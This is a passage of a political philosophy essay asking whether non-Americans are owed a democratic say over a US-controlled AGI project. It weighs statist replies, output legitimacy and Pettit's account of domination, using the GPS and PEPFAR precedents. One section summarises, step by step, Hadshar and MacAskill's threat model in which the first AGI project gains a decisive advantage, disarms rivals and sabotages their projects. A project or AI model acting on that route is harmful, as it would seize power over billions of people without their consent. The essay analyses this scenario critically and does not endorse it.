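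The case is less clear if the government instead threatens to disable foreign data centres by cyberattack. Abizadeh treats force against a person as sufficient for coercion but leaves open whether other methods count, and such an attack would use no force against anyone. On a strict reading, a state that could stop every rival this way might therefore coerce nobody, although it would control the whole world's access to the technology. The concept of effective power describes that state's position better than coercion does.

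For Miller, a ban on building AGI would clearly be prevention, because it rules out one act that hardly anyone could perform. On its own, the ban leaves most people's options almost unchanged, and a refusal to sell AGI may do the same. But the two policies should be judged together, because a country facing only one of them might still build or buy AGI, while a country facing both can get it only with American permission.

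*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, holds that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. By that standard, an export ban that Congress renewed each year would probably not need such legitimation abroad. A permanent monopoly on AGI would, because people abroad would neither have chosen it nor be able to wait it out.

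### How an AGI project could become a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. They assume that developers can make an AI behave as intended. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Somebody must decide which values and rules to train into the AGI. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including over unclear cases and later changes. The board would then control how the AGI behaves, and how its successors behave.

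2. AGI sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces better AI, and the project soon has superintelligence.

3. Unless others check it quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely.

4. The project can use that lead to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and to stop rivals from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could also automate more than 99 percent of the economy and raise an army very fast.

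At that moment the project would determine what happened next in the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but only if it chose to. Hadshar and MacAskill call these feats speculative but consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. The speed of improvement determines how much the American lead of about 93 days over the best Chinese open-weight model matters. If AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubled once a year, the leader would be about 19 percent ahead, which would be a commercial nuisance to rivals. If it doubled every two weeks, the leader would be about a hundred times ahead, which could leave rivals defenceless.

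A slower transition weakens the third step most, because it gives competitors time to catch up and governments time to notice and respond. Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and can take it over. A project run by the American government would not face that check, but other states could threaten war or cut off components that chipmakers need unless the project shared the model's weights.

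Bringing in allies weakens this outside check. A coalition would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain. If the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, stayed outside, it could bargain for access, and other outsiders might benefit from what it won. If it joined, it would have a reason to protect the coalition's lead. The allies might use their votes to restrain the project, but by joining they would also make it harder for anyone else to restrain it.

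### Affected in the slow case, ruled in the fast one

If the transition is slow, most non-Americans are affected by US-controlled AGI without being ruled by it. Ngozi may lose her job to a model trained in California, but the Nigerian government still makes the laws she lives under and can tax, regulate or ban the model. The all-subjected principle gives her a say in matters such as American laws that apply in Lagos, and perhaps in the usage policy she accepts as a customer. It does not give her a say in whether to build AGI. Someone who thinks she deserves a say in that decision has to rely on the all-affected principle.

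If the transition is fast, she is ruled even if the Nigerian parliament goes on meeting, because it would keep only the powers the project left it. The principle then gives her a claim as strong as Dana's, because the claim depends only on subjection and both women are subject to the same power. Goodin and Arrhenius mention apartheid South Africa, where only people who were not black could vote on laws that governed only black people. The match is imperfect because an American AGI project in the fast case would also rule Americans, but about 96 percent of the people it ruled would have no vote.

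A coalition with a billion citizens would reduce that figure to about 88 percent. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether self-government comes in degrees, which Andrić leaves open. If it does, humanity as a whole would govern itself slightly more, but if it is all or nothing, a partial gain would not count. In either case, people outside the coalition would still have no say.

### The timing problem

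Subjection is therefore easiest to prove when it is too late to matter. Before anyone builds AGI, its developers can truthfully say that they rule nobody abroad. Once a project has a decisive advantage, the people it rules can show that they were owed a vote on the decision to build AGI, but by then that decision has been made, and nobody can force the project to share control of what comes next.

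Nobody is subject to a law before it passes, so Goodin and Arrhenius word the all-subjected principle to cover everyone who would be subject to the law if it were enacted. They then ask how soon and how certainly a person must become subject to it to get a vote. Requiring that this be immediate and certain would exclude too many people, such as a 17-year-old American boy who will almost certainly fall under the rule that men must register for possible conscription at 18. But if any likelihood of becoming subject to the law sooner or later is enough, nearly everyone gets a vote on nearly everything, since an Australian might one day move to Sweden and open a betting website there.

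They also suggest that it may matter whether someone has to do anything to become subject. The Australian comes under Swedish law only if he chooses to move, and he can read the law before deciding. Ngozi would come under the power of an AGI project without doing anything. In this respect she is more like an American who may one day need federal disaster relief. Most Americans will never need it, but Goodin and Arrhenius think it reasonable to give a vote on the relief law to everyone who might come under it in a disaster.

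Ngozi's claim is stronger than that of the boy of 17 in one respect. If he dislikes the registration law, then once he is old enough he can vote for candidates who promise to repeal it. Democracies can reasonably leave out people who will be subject to a law only later, because those people will be able to vote by then. Once the project had a decisive advantage, Ngozi would have a say only if the project gave her one, so if her claim has no force before that point, it may never have any.

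An obvious objection is that this argument applies too widely. Any powerful weapons programme carries some chance that its owner will come to rule others. In 1942 one could have argued that the atomic bomb would put the whole world under American power, and that Brazilians therefore deserved a say in building it. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not become a world government. Forecasts of world rule can be wrong, and a principle that treated each one as fact would give foreigners a vote on much of American defence policy.

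But uncertainty weakens the claim people have now without removing it. If subjection comes in degrees, as Goodin and Arrhenius argue, a likely ruler owes more than an unlikely one to the people it may come to rule, and it can owe them a hearing or a veto on some matters before it owes them an equal vote. A project that expects an intelligence explosion and plans around it would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

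People abroad therefore seem entitled to a limited say before AGI exists if the project is reasonably likely to end up ruling them, they couldn't avoid its rule, and nobody could reverse it afterwards. They would have a say in the choices that fix how the project could later treat them, above all who may change the model's values and when the project may use force, but not necessarily in every product release. A promise to give them a vote if the project ever gained a decisive advantage would be no substitute, because by then they couldn't enforce it.

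## The reply that a nation answers to its own citizens

Statists hold that duties of democratic inclusion exist only, or mainly, among people who share a state. They would say that if the American government builds AGI, it is accountable for it to Dana, who pays its taxes and obeys its laws, and that Ngozi should take her complaints to the Nigerian government. Most statists think foreigners matter too, but that people who live under one government owe each other more than they owe the rest of humanity. They disagree about why.

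### Subjects and authors of the same laws

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known explanation in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so it expects them to uphold even the laws they voted against. Each citizen is therefore subject to the laws and, in a sense, one of their authors. Nagel thinks this entitles her to ask why a system she has to support leaves her worse off than others through no fault of her own, and that duties of equality arise because the state owes her an answer.

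Nobody asks foreigners to uphold American law. Nagel uses the example of immigration. Visa rules can change a foreigner's life, but the state only enforces them against him and does not ask him to accept them as his own. It must respect his basic human rights, but it need not show that it gave his interests equal weight. Abizadeh thinks the threat of force at the border is enough to create a democratic claim, whereas Nagel thinks the force must come with a demand for allegiance.

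Nagel was writing about wealth and opportunity, but his argument extends naturally to votes, since voting is how citizens usually take part in making law. On his view, an American refusal to sell AGI in Nigeria would resemble the refusal of a visa.

The philosopher Michael Blake had relied on coercion alone in a 2001 article. Coercion threatens people's autonomy, so whoever coerces them owes them a justification, and what counts as a justification depends on what the coercion does. American property and tax law determines by force who owns what in the United States. If that law makes the shareholders of an AI company enormously rich, Dana can ask why she should respect their property, and a good answer has to compare her position with theirs. Ngozi does not live under that law. Blake thinks that she, like everyone, has a claim to enough for an autonomous life, but no claim against being much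 poorer than Americans. If the United States threatened to imprison foreigners who trained an AGI, it would owe them a justification for the threat, but not for everything else it did with the technology.

### Why democracy may need a state

The political theorist Sarah Song reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by asking what democracy needs in order to work. Voters are political equals only if someone secures their freedom to speak, organise and learn what the government is doing. They also need enough solidarity to take part and trust each other, and representatives who know which people they answer to. Song argued that territorial states supply these conditions. An electorate defined by who is affected or coerced would be too large to do so, and too unstable because its membership would change with every decision.

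Miller explains why stability matters for equality. The minority has no influence on the result of a single vote, but over many votes each person can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. This isn't true if the same majority wins every time, so he wants boundaries that enclose people whose interests are closely connected. Solidarity also helps, because it encourages losers to obey laws they dislike and winners to avoid measures that a minority could not accept.

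A one-off world vote on AGI would have none of these features. Americans who lost could not expect to win a later vote and would have little reason to trust the winners to spare their interests. This is a serious argument against an equal global vote, but a weaker one against a hearing, which doesn't require people to take turns at winning.

Each of Miller's three remedies for a dispute like the one over the dam changes a different variable: the *constituency* (the people entitled to take part), the *domain* (the area and population to which decisions apply), or the *scope* (the issues on the agenda). The scope of Oxford City Council, for example, includes rubbish collection in Oxford but not health services. Ideally the three match, so that people decide only for the place they alone inhabit and only on issues that are theirs to settle.

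A US-controlled AGI would have an American constituency but, for some decisions, a worldwide domain. A statist can respond by shrinking the domain or the scope instead of enlarging the constituency. Miller thinks states should stop making laws that bind people abroad, except where self-defence requires it, and make reciprocal arrangements with other governments instead. On that view, the US government could set rules for laboratories in California but would have to negotiate about laboratories in Bangalore.

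Reducing the scope would move some decisions, such as how much catastrophic risk a developer may take, to an international body. Miller accepts that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even if no electorate controls them directly. A statist can therefore reject a world vote on AGI and still favour a treaty.

### Earlier national programmes

The statist case looks strongest for a strategic technology that one nation pays for, hosts and defends. American taxpayers would fund a federal AGI project, American towns would supply its land and electricity, and American cities would be likely targets if a rival attacked it. People abroad would bear few of these burdens.

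The reply also has precedents. The US military built the Global Positioning System and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. Ship captains worldwide relied on that signal, but foreigners had no vote on its quality, just as they had none on the Apollo programme or the atomic bomb.

The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent for the theory that governments answer to their own citizens, because the project that built it was secret. Even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. If a federal AGI project were equally secret, Dana would have little more control over it than Ngozi, and a statist would have to call it illegitimate at home.

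The satellite precedent also depends on foreigners having an alternative. European governments that disliked relying on an American military signal built their own system, Galileo. If the United States used AGI to stop rival projects, no other country could build its own AGI.

Americans are also not the only people who pay for AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) put the number of users of the leading American AI platforms at a billion, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Subscriptions from users abroad help fund the next models. A statist can correctly answer that buying a product does not make anyone a citizen. But then paying for the technology cannot be what gives Americans an exclusive right to decide, and the case for that right has to rest on their sharing a state.

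### The US government's position

The Trump administration has publicly defended a form of statism since 2025. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints in part with comments, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. That September, Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported.

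Kratsios repeated this in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the last day of a summit where, according to AFP (2026), governments were preparing a joint statement on AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and he warned other countries against international efforts that would sacrifice their "national self-determination".

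In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also quotes him as open to working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. On 25 June he offered governments "innovation sovereignty", which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as an alternative to building every layer of the technology at home.

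President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this remark with the request for international oversight that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to make there. Trump said that the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

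This is one administration's policy. Kamala Harris (2024) had said in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* that a technology with global impact "requires global action".

The administration's officials combine a claim about results, that international bureaucracy would slow growth, with the statist argument that each nation should govern AI for its own people. The statist argument gives Nigeria good reason to insist on its own rules for AI in Nigerian schools, but it does much less to justify a US decision to deploy a dangerous AGI, because no government can confine a risk of human extinction to its own country.

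### Harm, fair shares and participation

Outsiders might claim protection from harm, a fair share of the benefits, or a part in the decision. Statists treat these claims very differently.

People who give this reply readily grant that foreigners are owed protection from harm. Nagel's basic rights hold against every government, and international law has a no-harm rule, which lawyers usually trace to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, the smelter's sulphur fumes drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation and the smelter had to control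 its emissions, but the Washington farmers got no share of the smelter's profits and no vote on how to run it.

The rule has since come to cover more than fumes. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadians had no say in the Soviet space programme, but the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

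Compensation comes too late for a catastrophe, but in 2001 the UN's International Law Commission also drafted articles on preventing hazardous activities from causing significant physical harm across borders. Their definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is what many experts fear from AGI. A state planning such an activity should assess the risk, notify the states it may affect and consult them. If the states cannot agree, the one planning the activity may still go ahead, but it has to take the others' interests into account.

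The articles are not a treaty, and because they cover only physical harm, they leave out the call-centre workers in Manila. Still, they show that even protecting people from harm can require hearing from them. A statist who accepts the no-harm rule should accept that the United States ought to consult Nigeria before raising the chance that everyone there dies by one percentage point.

Enforcement is a weakness, because a right gives limited protection when the other party can decline to have it judged. The Trail tribunal existed because Canada agreed to it. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Nigeria could usually sue it there only with American consent or under a treaty that allowed the suit.

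Statists mostly deny outsiders a fair share. Nagel's and Blake's arguments give a reason why the $680 billion of AI revenue that Congress had to spend belongs to Americans, which the all-affected principle did not. On this view, the distribution has to be fair among Americans because they live under the system of law and tax that produced the money. Foreigners in desperate need are owed help, but not an equal share.

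That duty to help could still be expensive. If AGI left a billion people without any income, raising each of them to $3 a day would take about $1.1 trillion a year. If Ngozi were one of the destitute, the humanitarian minimum would give her $1,095, compared with $84 from an equal worldwide split of the $680 billion. Other rich countries would owe part of this, but a statist who takes the minimum seriously may have to support larger transfers than an egalitarian who divides only the AI revenue.

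Statists object most strongly to giving outsiders a part in the decision. They can point to Miller's job candidates, who are owed fair consideration but not a seat on the selection committee. That comparison works because the committee is impartial. An American government deciding whether to deploy AGI is more like a candidate who also sits on the committee, which gives outsiders a reason to want their own representative involved in the decision.

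### Cohen and Sabel's reply to Nagel

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel answered Nagel in 2006 in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"). They objected that he recognises only two levels of duty, full equality owed to fellow citizens and humanitarian concern owed to everyone else. They argued for an intermediate duty, which they called inclusion. It requires people who make consequential rules for others to give due consideration to the interests of those affected, explain the rules and let people contest them, even if the rule-makers do not owe everyone equal treatment.

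One of Cohen and Sabel's examples is the World Trade Organization. Countries are legally free to leave it, but few realistically can, so its rules apply to ordinary people who have no realistic way to escape them. Nagel regarded such bodies as bargains between governments, each acting for its own citizens, and thought they raised no question of justice between individuals. Cohen and Sabel thought this view was too simple because leaving is not a realistic option for most members.

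American officials have given some evidence that AI meets the same condition. Kratsios told the governments in New Delhi that complete technological self-containment was "unrealistic for any country". He advised them to adopt the best available technology now, which he said was American, while their own companies caught up. If he is right, a country that refuses American AI will be much worse off, and its people have a claim to reasons and a hearing when the terms change.

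The argument is hard to apply to AGI because the World Trade Organization is a shared body with agreed rules, whereas a US government that restricted access to AGI would be acting alone. But if duties of inclusion arose only inside shared bodies, a powerful state could avoid them by refusing to join any. It makes more sense to base the duty on the features that worried Cohen and Sabel, which were the importance of the decisions and the lack of a way to opt out. Decisions may be more important and harder to opt out of when one state makes them alone.

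### Goodin against electorates drawn by geography

Song and Miller's arguments rely on people within a state having closely connected interests. Goodin replies that geography was only ever a rough guide to such connections. Besides his argument that neighbours affect each other more, he considers one from efficiency. A firm hires staff because negotiating with a new worker every morning would be wasteful. Similarly, people who deal with each other constantly save effort by adopting standing rules and one authority to apply them. If people in Lagos come to depend on American AI every day for their work and medical care, the same argument gives them and Americans a reason to share rules, at least about AI.

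He also answers the worry about unstable electorates. Federal systems give one authority power over some matters and leave the rest to others, so a standing body that included foreigners could deal with AGI while Congress kept control of American schools. The wider electorate would then have a fixed membership and make a series of decisions, on which different groups might win at different times.

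But it would not create solidarity, and on this point Song and Miller have the stronger argument for now. People who share no news media, parties or history of compromise may vote as national blocs. But Miller leaves open whether solidarity needs a common culture or can grow as people cooperate politically. If it can grow, its absence today is a reason to start by giving non-Americans a limited say rather than none.

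Goodin also suspects a less principled motive. Middle-class men who won the vote in Britain in 1832 soon lost interest in extending it to workers, since each new voter would dilute their power. Americans have the same incentive. This is a reason to check whether people who use Song's and Miller's arguments also accept the duties that come with them, such as consultation and keeping American law out of other countries, though it does not refute the arguments themselves.

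### If AGI ends self-government elsewhere

The right to self-government that statists defend belongs to every people. If Americans may govern themselves because they share a state, so may Nigerians. Kratsios appealed to this idea when he urged other countries to chart their own "national destiny". Yet the Action Plan, in the extract that CNAS reprints, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. If that happens, most peoples will live under standards that another people wrote.

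If the American project came to act as a world government, a statist could not defend it by saying that each nation answers to its own citizens, because a government such as Nigeria's would no longer have the power to answer to its citizens.

One response is to keep the electorate American and forbid the United States from using AGI to control other countries. This fits Miller's preference for a smaller domain, and it would preserve Nigerian self-government as long as American leaders obeyed the rule. But Nigerians could not enforce it, so their independence would depend on each new president's restraint.

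Another is to help other nations avoid dependence. At the UN on 22 September 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that nobody wanted to be a great power's vassal and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). Outsiders could use it without asking Washington, which would give them some independence but no say in American decisions. If a coalition kept its model closed, outsiders would not gain even that independence. Each allied government would answer to its own citizens, as statists want, and would have no duty to bargain on Nigeria's behalf.

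A statist could also concede that Nigerians had become subjects of the project and that it now owed them what a ruler owes its subjects. Nagel says something similar about colonies. A colonial power expects the people it rules to uphold its laws, so in a sense it governs in their name, and it owes them justice even though they did not choose it. On this view, a project that gave Nigeria laws would owe Nigerians a great deal, while one that only sabotaged their data centres and asked for no allegiance would owe them much less. It is hard to believe that a ruler can reduce its duties by caring less about whether people accept its rule.

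Nagel expected any path to global justice to begin with effective but illegitimate global institutions, whose subjects would then demand fair treatment. National history gives this some support. Kings built states by force, and their subjects later won parliaments, partly because kings needed their taxes and military service. A government with AGI might need neither from Nigerians, who would then lack that leverage.

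## The defence that good results make US control legitimate

Defenders of US control can grant that people abroad would have no leverage over an American AGI project and answer that they will not need any, because the project will treat them well. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build AGI first and gain enormous power over everyone else.

2. Of the countries that could realistically be first, a democracy is the safest, and the United States is the democracy most likely to win.

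3. The United States will share the benefits with the rest of the world.

4. People abroad will therefore do better under American control than under any realistic alternative, so they have reason to accept it without a vote.

Even if US control of AGI served non-Americans well, that would not by itself give the United States a right to decide for them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) point out that an institution can promote a person's interests without being legitimate. A castaway has every reason to board the only ship that passes, but rescuing him does not give the captain a right to command him for the rest of his life. Defenders of US control therefore need to explain how serving people well creates a right to decide for them.

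### From Scharpf to benevolent hegemony

This defence most obviously rests on Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he argued that output legitimacy needs less solidarity than elections do. People have to trust a majority to accept its decisions, but they can accept an institution for its results if they have common interests broad and lasting enough to justify it. That makes output legitimacy easier to extend beyond the state. Americans and Nigerians have a common interest in AGI not killing everyone, but not in how to divide the revenue, so a good safety record would not entitle the US government to decide who gets the money. Scharpf also had in mind governments that courts and voters can check, whereas foreigners would mostly have to take the US government's word that the results were good.

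The idea that one country can serve the world by dominating it has a history in American foreign policy. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, Kristol and Kagan (1996) called on the United States to maintain a "benevolent global hegemony". They listed American actions from the previous six months, including deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, sending 20,000 troops to keep the peace in the former Yugoslavia and preventing a coup in Paraguay. They wrote that most major powers preferred American hegemony to the alternatives, and that America's allies worried more about its withdrawal than its dominance.

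Kristol and Kagan's main evidence was the support of Europe and Japan, which had American security guarantees. For everyone else they offered a Serbian politician's remark that satellites of the United States do better than other countries. That is a reason to side with Washington, but it is little evidence of how Washington treats countries that don't. Kristol and Kagan were confident that American power would stay benevolent because they thought the country's moral goals and national interests almost always coincide. With AGI the two could easily conflict, for example if American companies could earn more by replacing Kenyan workers than by training them.

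### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei promise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied the argument to AI in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks in that war, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

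He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful, because each side would fear that the other was about to break out and gain a permanent advantage. He mainly hopes for an alliance of democracies with a long enough lead to slow down when safety requires it. He writes that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference. The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months, far less than two years, unless the leading companies have much stronger models in private.

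Aschenbrenner promises outsiders protection from Chinese domination and a bargain modelled on the one over nuclear technology, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful uses in exchange for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. The nuclear bargain has a mixed record. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, a condition India had never agreed to. American deliveries stopped, and India had to turn to France for fuel. The United States had good reasons for the change, but India could not hold it to the original terms.

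In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain and gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, and says that leaving these countries behind would be a terrible moral failure.

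Amodei puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person. In the dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, roughly China's level when he wrote. But if the population also grew by 2.5 percent a year, income per person would reach about $9,700 after ten years.

By 2026 Amodei was writing more about the dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize power, and puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. If one country's military had powerful AI and no other country had anything comparable, he writes, fighting that country would be like a war between mice and humans. He would still arm democracies, but within limits, and he completely rules out a government using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. Those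 limits protect Dana in Ohio, but they do not stop the American government from watching Ngozi in Lagos. She would gain more from his proposed international taboo, which would treat the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity, though he admits that international norms have lost political support.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the most recent version of his proposal, Amodei says every coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to other countries, and the coalition would try to make staying out less and less attractive. Nigeria would therefore receive the benefits in return for joining and would be worse off if it declined.

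Both men stand to gain from American leadership in AI. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that, according to Aalborg University, manages more than $1.5 billion. That does not make them wrong, but there is a bigger problem, which is that neither can commit the US government to sharing anything. The officials who can, such as Kratsios, have encouraged other countries to adopt American AI, a much smaller promise.

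### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, wanted a standard of legitimacy less demanding than global democracy but stricter than state consent alone. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which states set up by agreement. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, which sets a precedent for applying it more widely. The standard's three main criteria are minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity.

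To be minimally acceptable, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, which mainly means violating basic human rights such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. An AGI project that sold its services and published designs for new drugs would pass. One that knowingly exposed everyone to a 1 percent risk of death might well fail, because it would endanger people's physical security. But the criterion does not necessarily require a project to help outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that whoever can provide something has a duty to do so. If the United States kept an AGI-designed malaria vaccine to itself, Nigerians would need a further argument to show that it owed them the vaccine.

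Comparative benefit means that the institution provides goods people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible, morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better and would not be too hard to set up. Defenders of US control usually compare it with Chinese control, but by this standard they also have to compare it with a coalition, an international project and delaying AGI. Aschenbrenner attempts this when he argues that treaties would collapse. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his story helps to create the race it describes. This is plausible, since a government that thinks a treaty is hopeless has little reason to negotiate one. A race also makes AGI more dangerous for everyone, because countries competing for an advantage may overlook safety, as Tallberg and colleagues note.

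An institution lacks integrity if its conduct departs badly and repeatedly from its own procedures or goals. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. OpenAI has failed in this way at least once. In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that the company planned to let people in much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but, as Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out, it never did. The US government is harder to accuse of breaking promises to outsiders only because it has made them so few.

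People outside an institution often cannot tell whether it meets these criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that it should explain its policies in public and give outside critics the information they need to challenge it. If it refuses, outsiders can reasonably assume the worst, as a buyer can when a used-car seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) reports that the process for choosing those models is classified and that the government will not publish the detailed rules. Because of this secrecy, neither Dana nor Ngozi can check whether the reviews make anyone safer.

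Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. A coalition project could meet that condition better than one run by the United States alone. But Buchanan and Keohane observe that democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Democracies are also richer than other states, so making an institution answer to them may harm the world's poorest people. Even if allied governments approved of an AGI project, Ngozi would still need a way to find out what it was doing and to challenge it.

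### A kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom provides the main objection to the defence from good results. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he discusses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the time allow him to forbid any of it. Pettit concludes that Nora is dominated, and therefore not free, because Torvald has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never uses it.

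Domination changes how people behave, because someone who depends on another person's goodwill has to work to keep it. A Nigerian president whose country's hospitals ran on American AGI would hesitate to vote against the United States at the UN, even if no American official had made a threat. Pettit has applied the idea to relations between states. He does not object to power as such. A tax office interferes with people's lives without dominating them if they share control of the government behind it. So he would not necessarily object to the United States building AGI, but he would object to the United States alone deciding how to use it on everyone else.

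Outsiders also cannot remove a US government that changes course. Dana can vote against a president who misuses AGI abroad, but Ngozi can only hope that Dana does. Kristol and Kagan complained that the overwhelming majority of Americans neither understood nor took part in their country's international mission, which is a reason to doubt that she will.

A government that hears no complaints from people abroad will also know less about what they need. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, partly because newspapers and opposition parties report hunger early. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than existed. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts democracy because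 it allows experiment and the correction of errors. But that is also a reason to listen to Nigerians, who would be the first to notice if an American medical system misread the symptoms of Lassa fever.

Defenders could reply that an AGI could interview millions of Nigerians every day and learn more about their needs than any election would reveal. The American government might then know what Nigerians need, but this knowledge would not give it a reason to care.

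The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit makes too much of unused power. In their view, a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, the strength of the objection depends on how unreliable American kindness is. The history of other benefits the US has provided gives some idea of this.

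### GPS and health aid

President Reagan promised the Global Positioning System to civilian users in 1983. The military added error to the civilian signal until President Clinton ended the practice in 2000, and the official standard during that time was accuracy to within about 100 metres. At one American measuring station, 95 percent of readings fell within 45 metres of the true position before the change and within 6.3 metres after it. No president has restored the error since, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add it.

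American self-interest helps protect foreign GPS users, because the same broadcast serves everyone. Degrading it worldwide would hurt Americans too, and the research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. The government went further by buying satellites without the feature that degrades the civilian signal, because it gave up a power instead of promising not to use it. This reduces domination in Pettit's sense, though not completely, because American forces can still jam the signal in a particular region.

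Health aid has been much less secure. Amodei names PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad, among the efforts that have saved tens of millions of lives. In September 2024 it was supporting treatment for 20.6 million people. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump froze foreign aid, and some clinics turned patients away before officials exempted life-saving treatment. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that American health aid fell by 67 percent that year, or more than $9 billion. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the cuts at USAID, the American aid agency, could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that the cuts last, and the actual number will depend on how much of the lost funding other donors and governments replace.

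American democracy did limit the damage. For 2026 Congress voted about $9.4 billion for global health, far more than the administration had requested. But the patients could not make Congress do this. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to its own health budget in February 2025, which helped because other suppliers sell the drugs. If only one country had AGI, Nigeria could not replace lost access to it at any price.

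Access to AGI would probably resemble health aid more than GPS. Every request would pass through computers that the provider controls, so the United States could cut off one country without harming its own citizens. Even a small risk of this adds up. If each presidential election carried a 10 percent chance of producing a government that cut Nigeria off, Ngozi would have about a 65 percent chance of losing access at least once in the next 40 years. Publishing the model's weights would make her access more secure than that of GPS users, because nobody could take the weights back, but it would give a dangerous model to anyone who wanted it.

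### Whether a Chinese AGI would be worse

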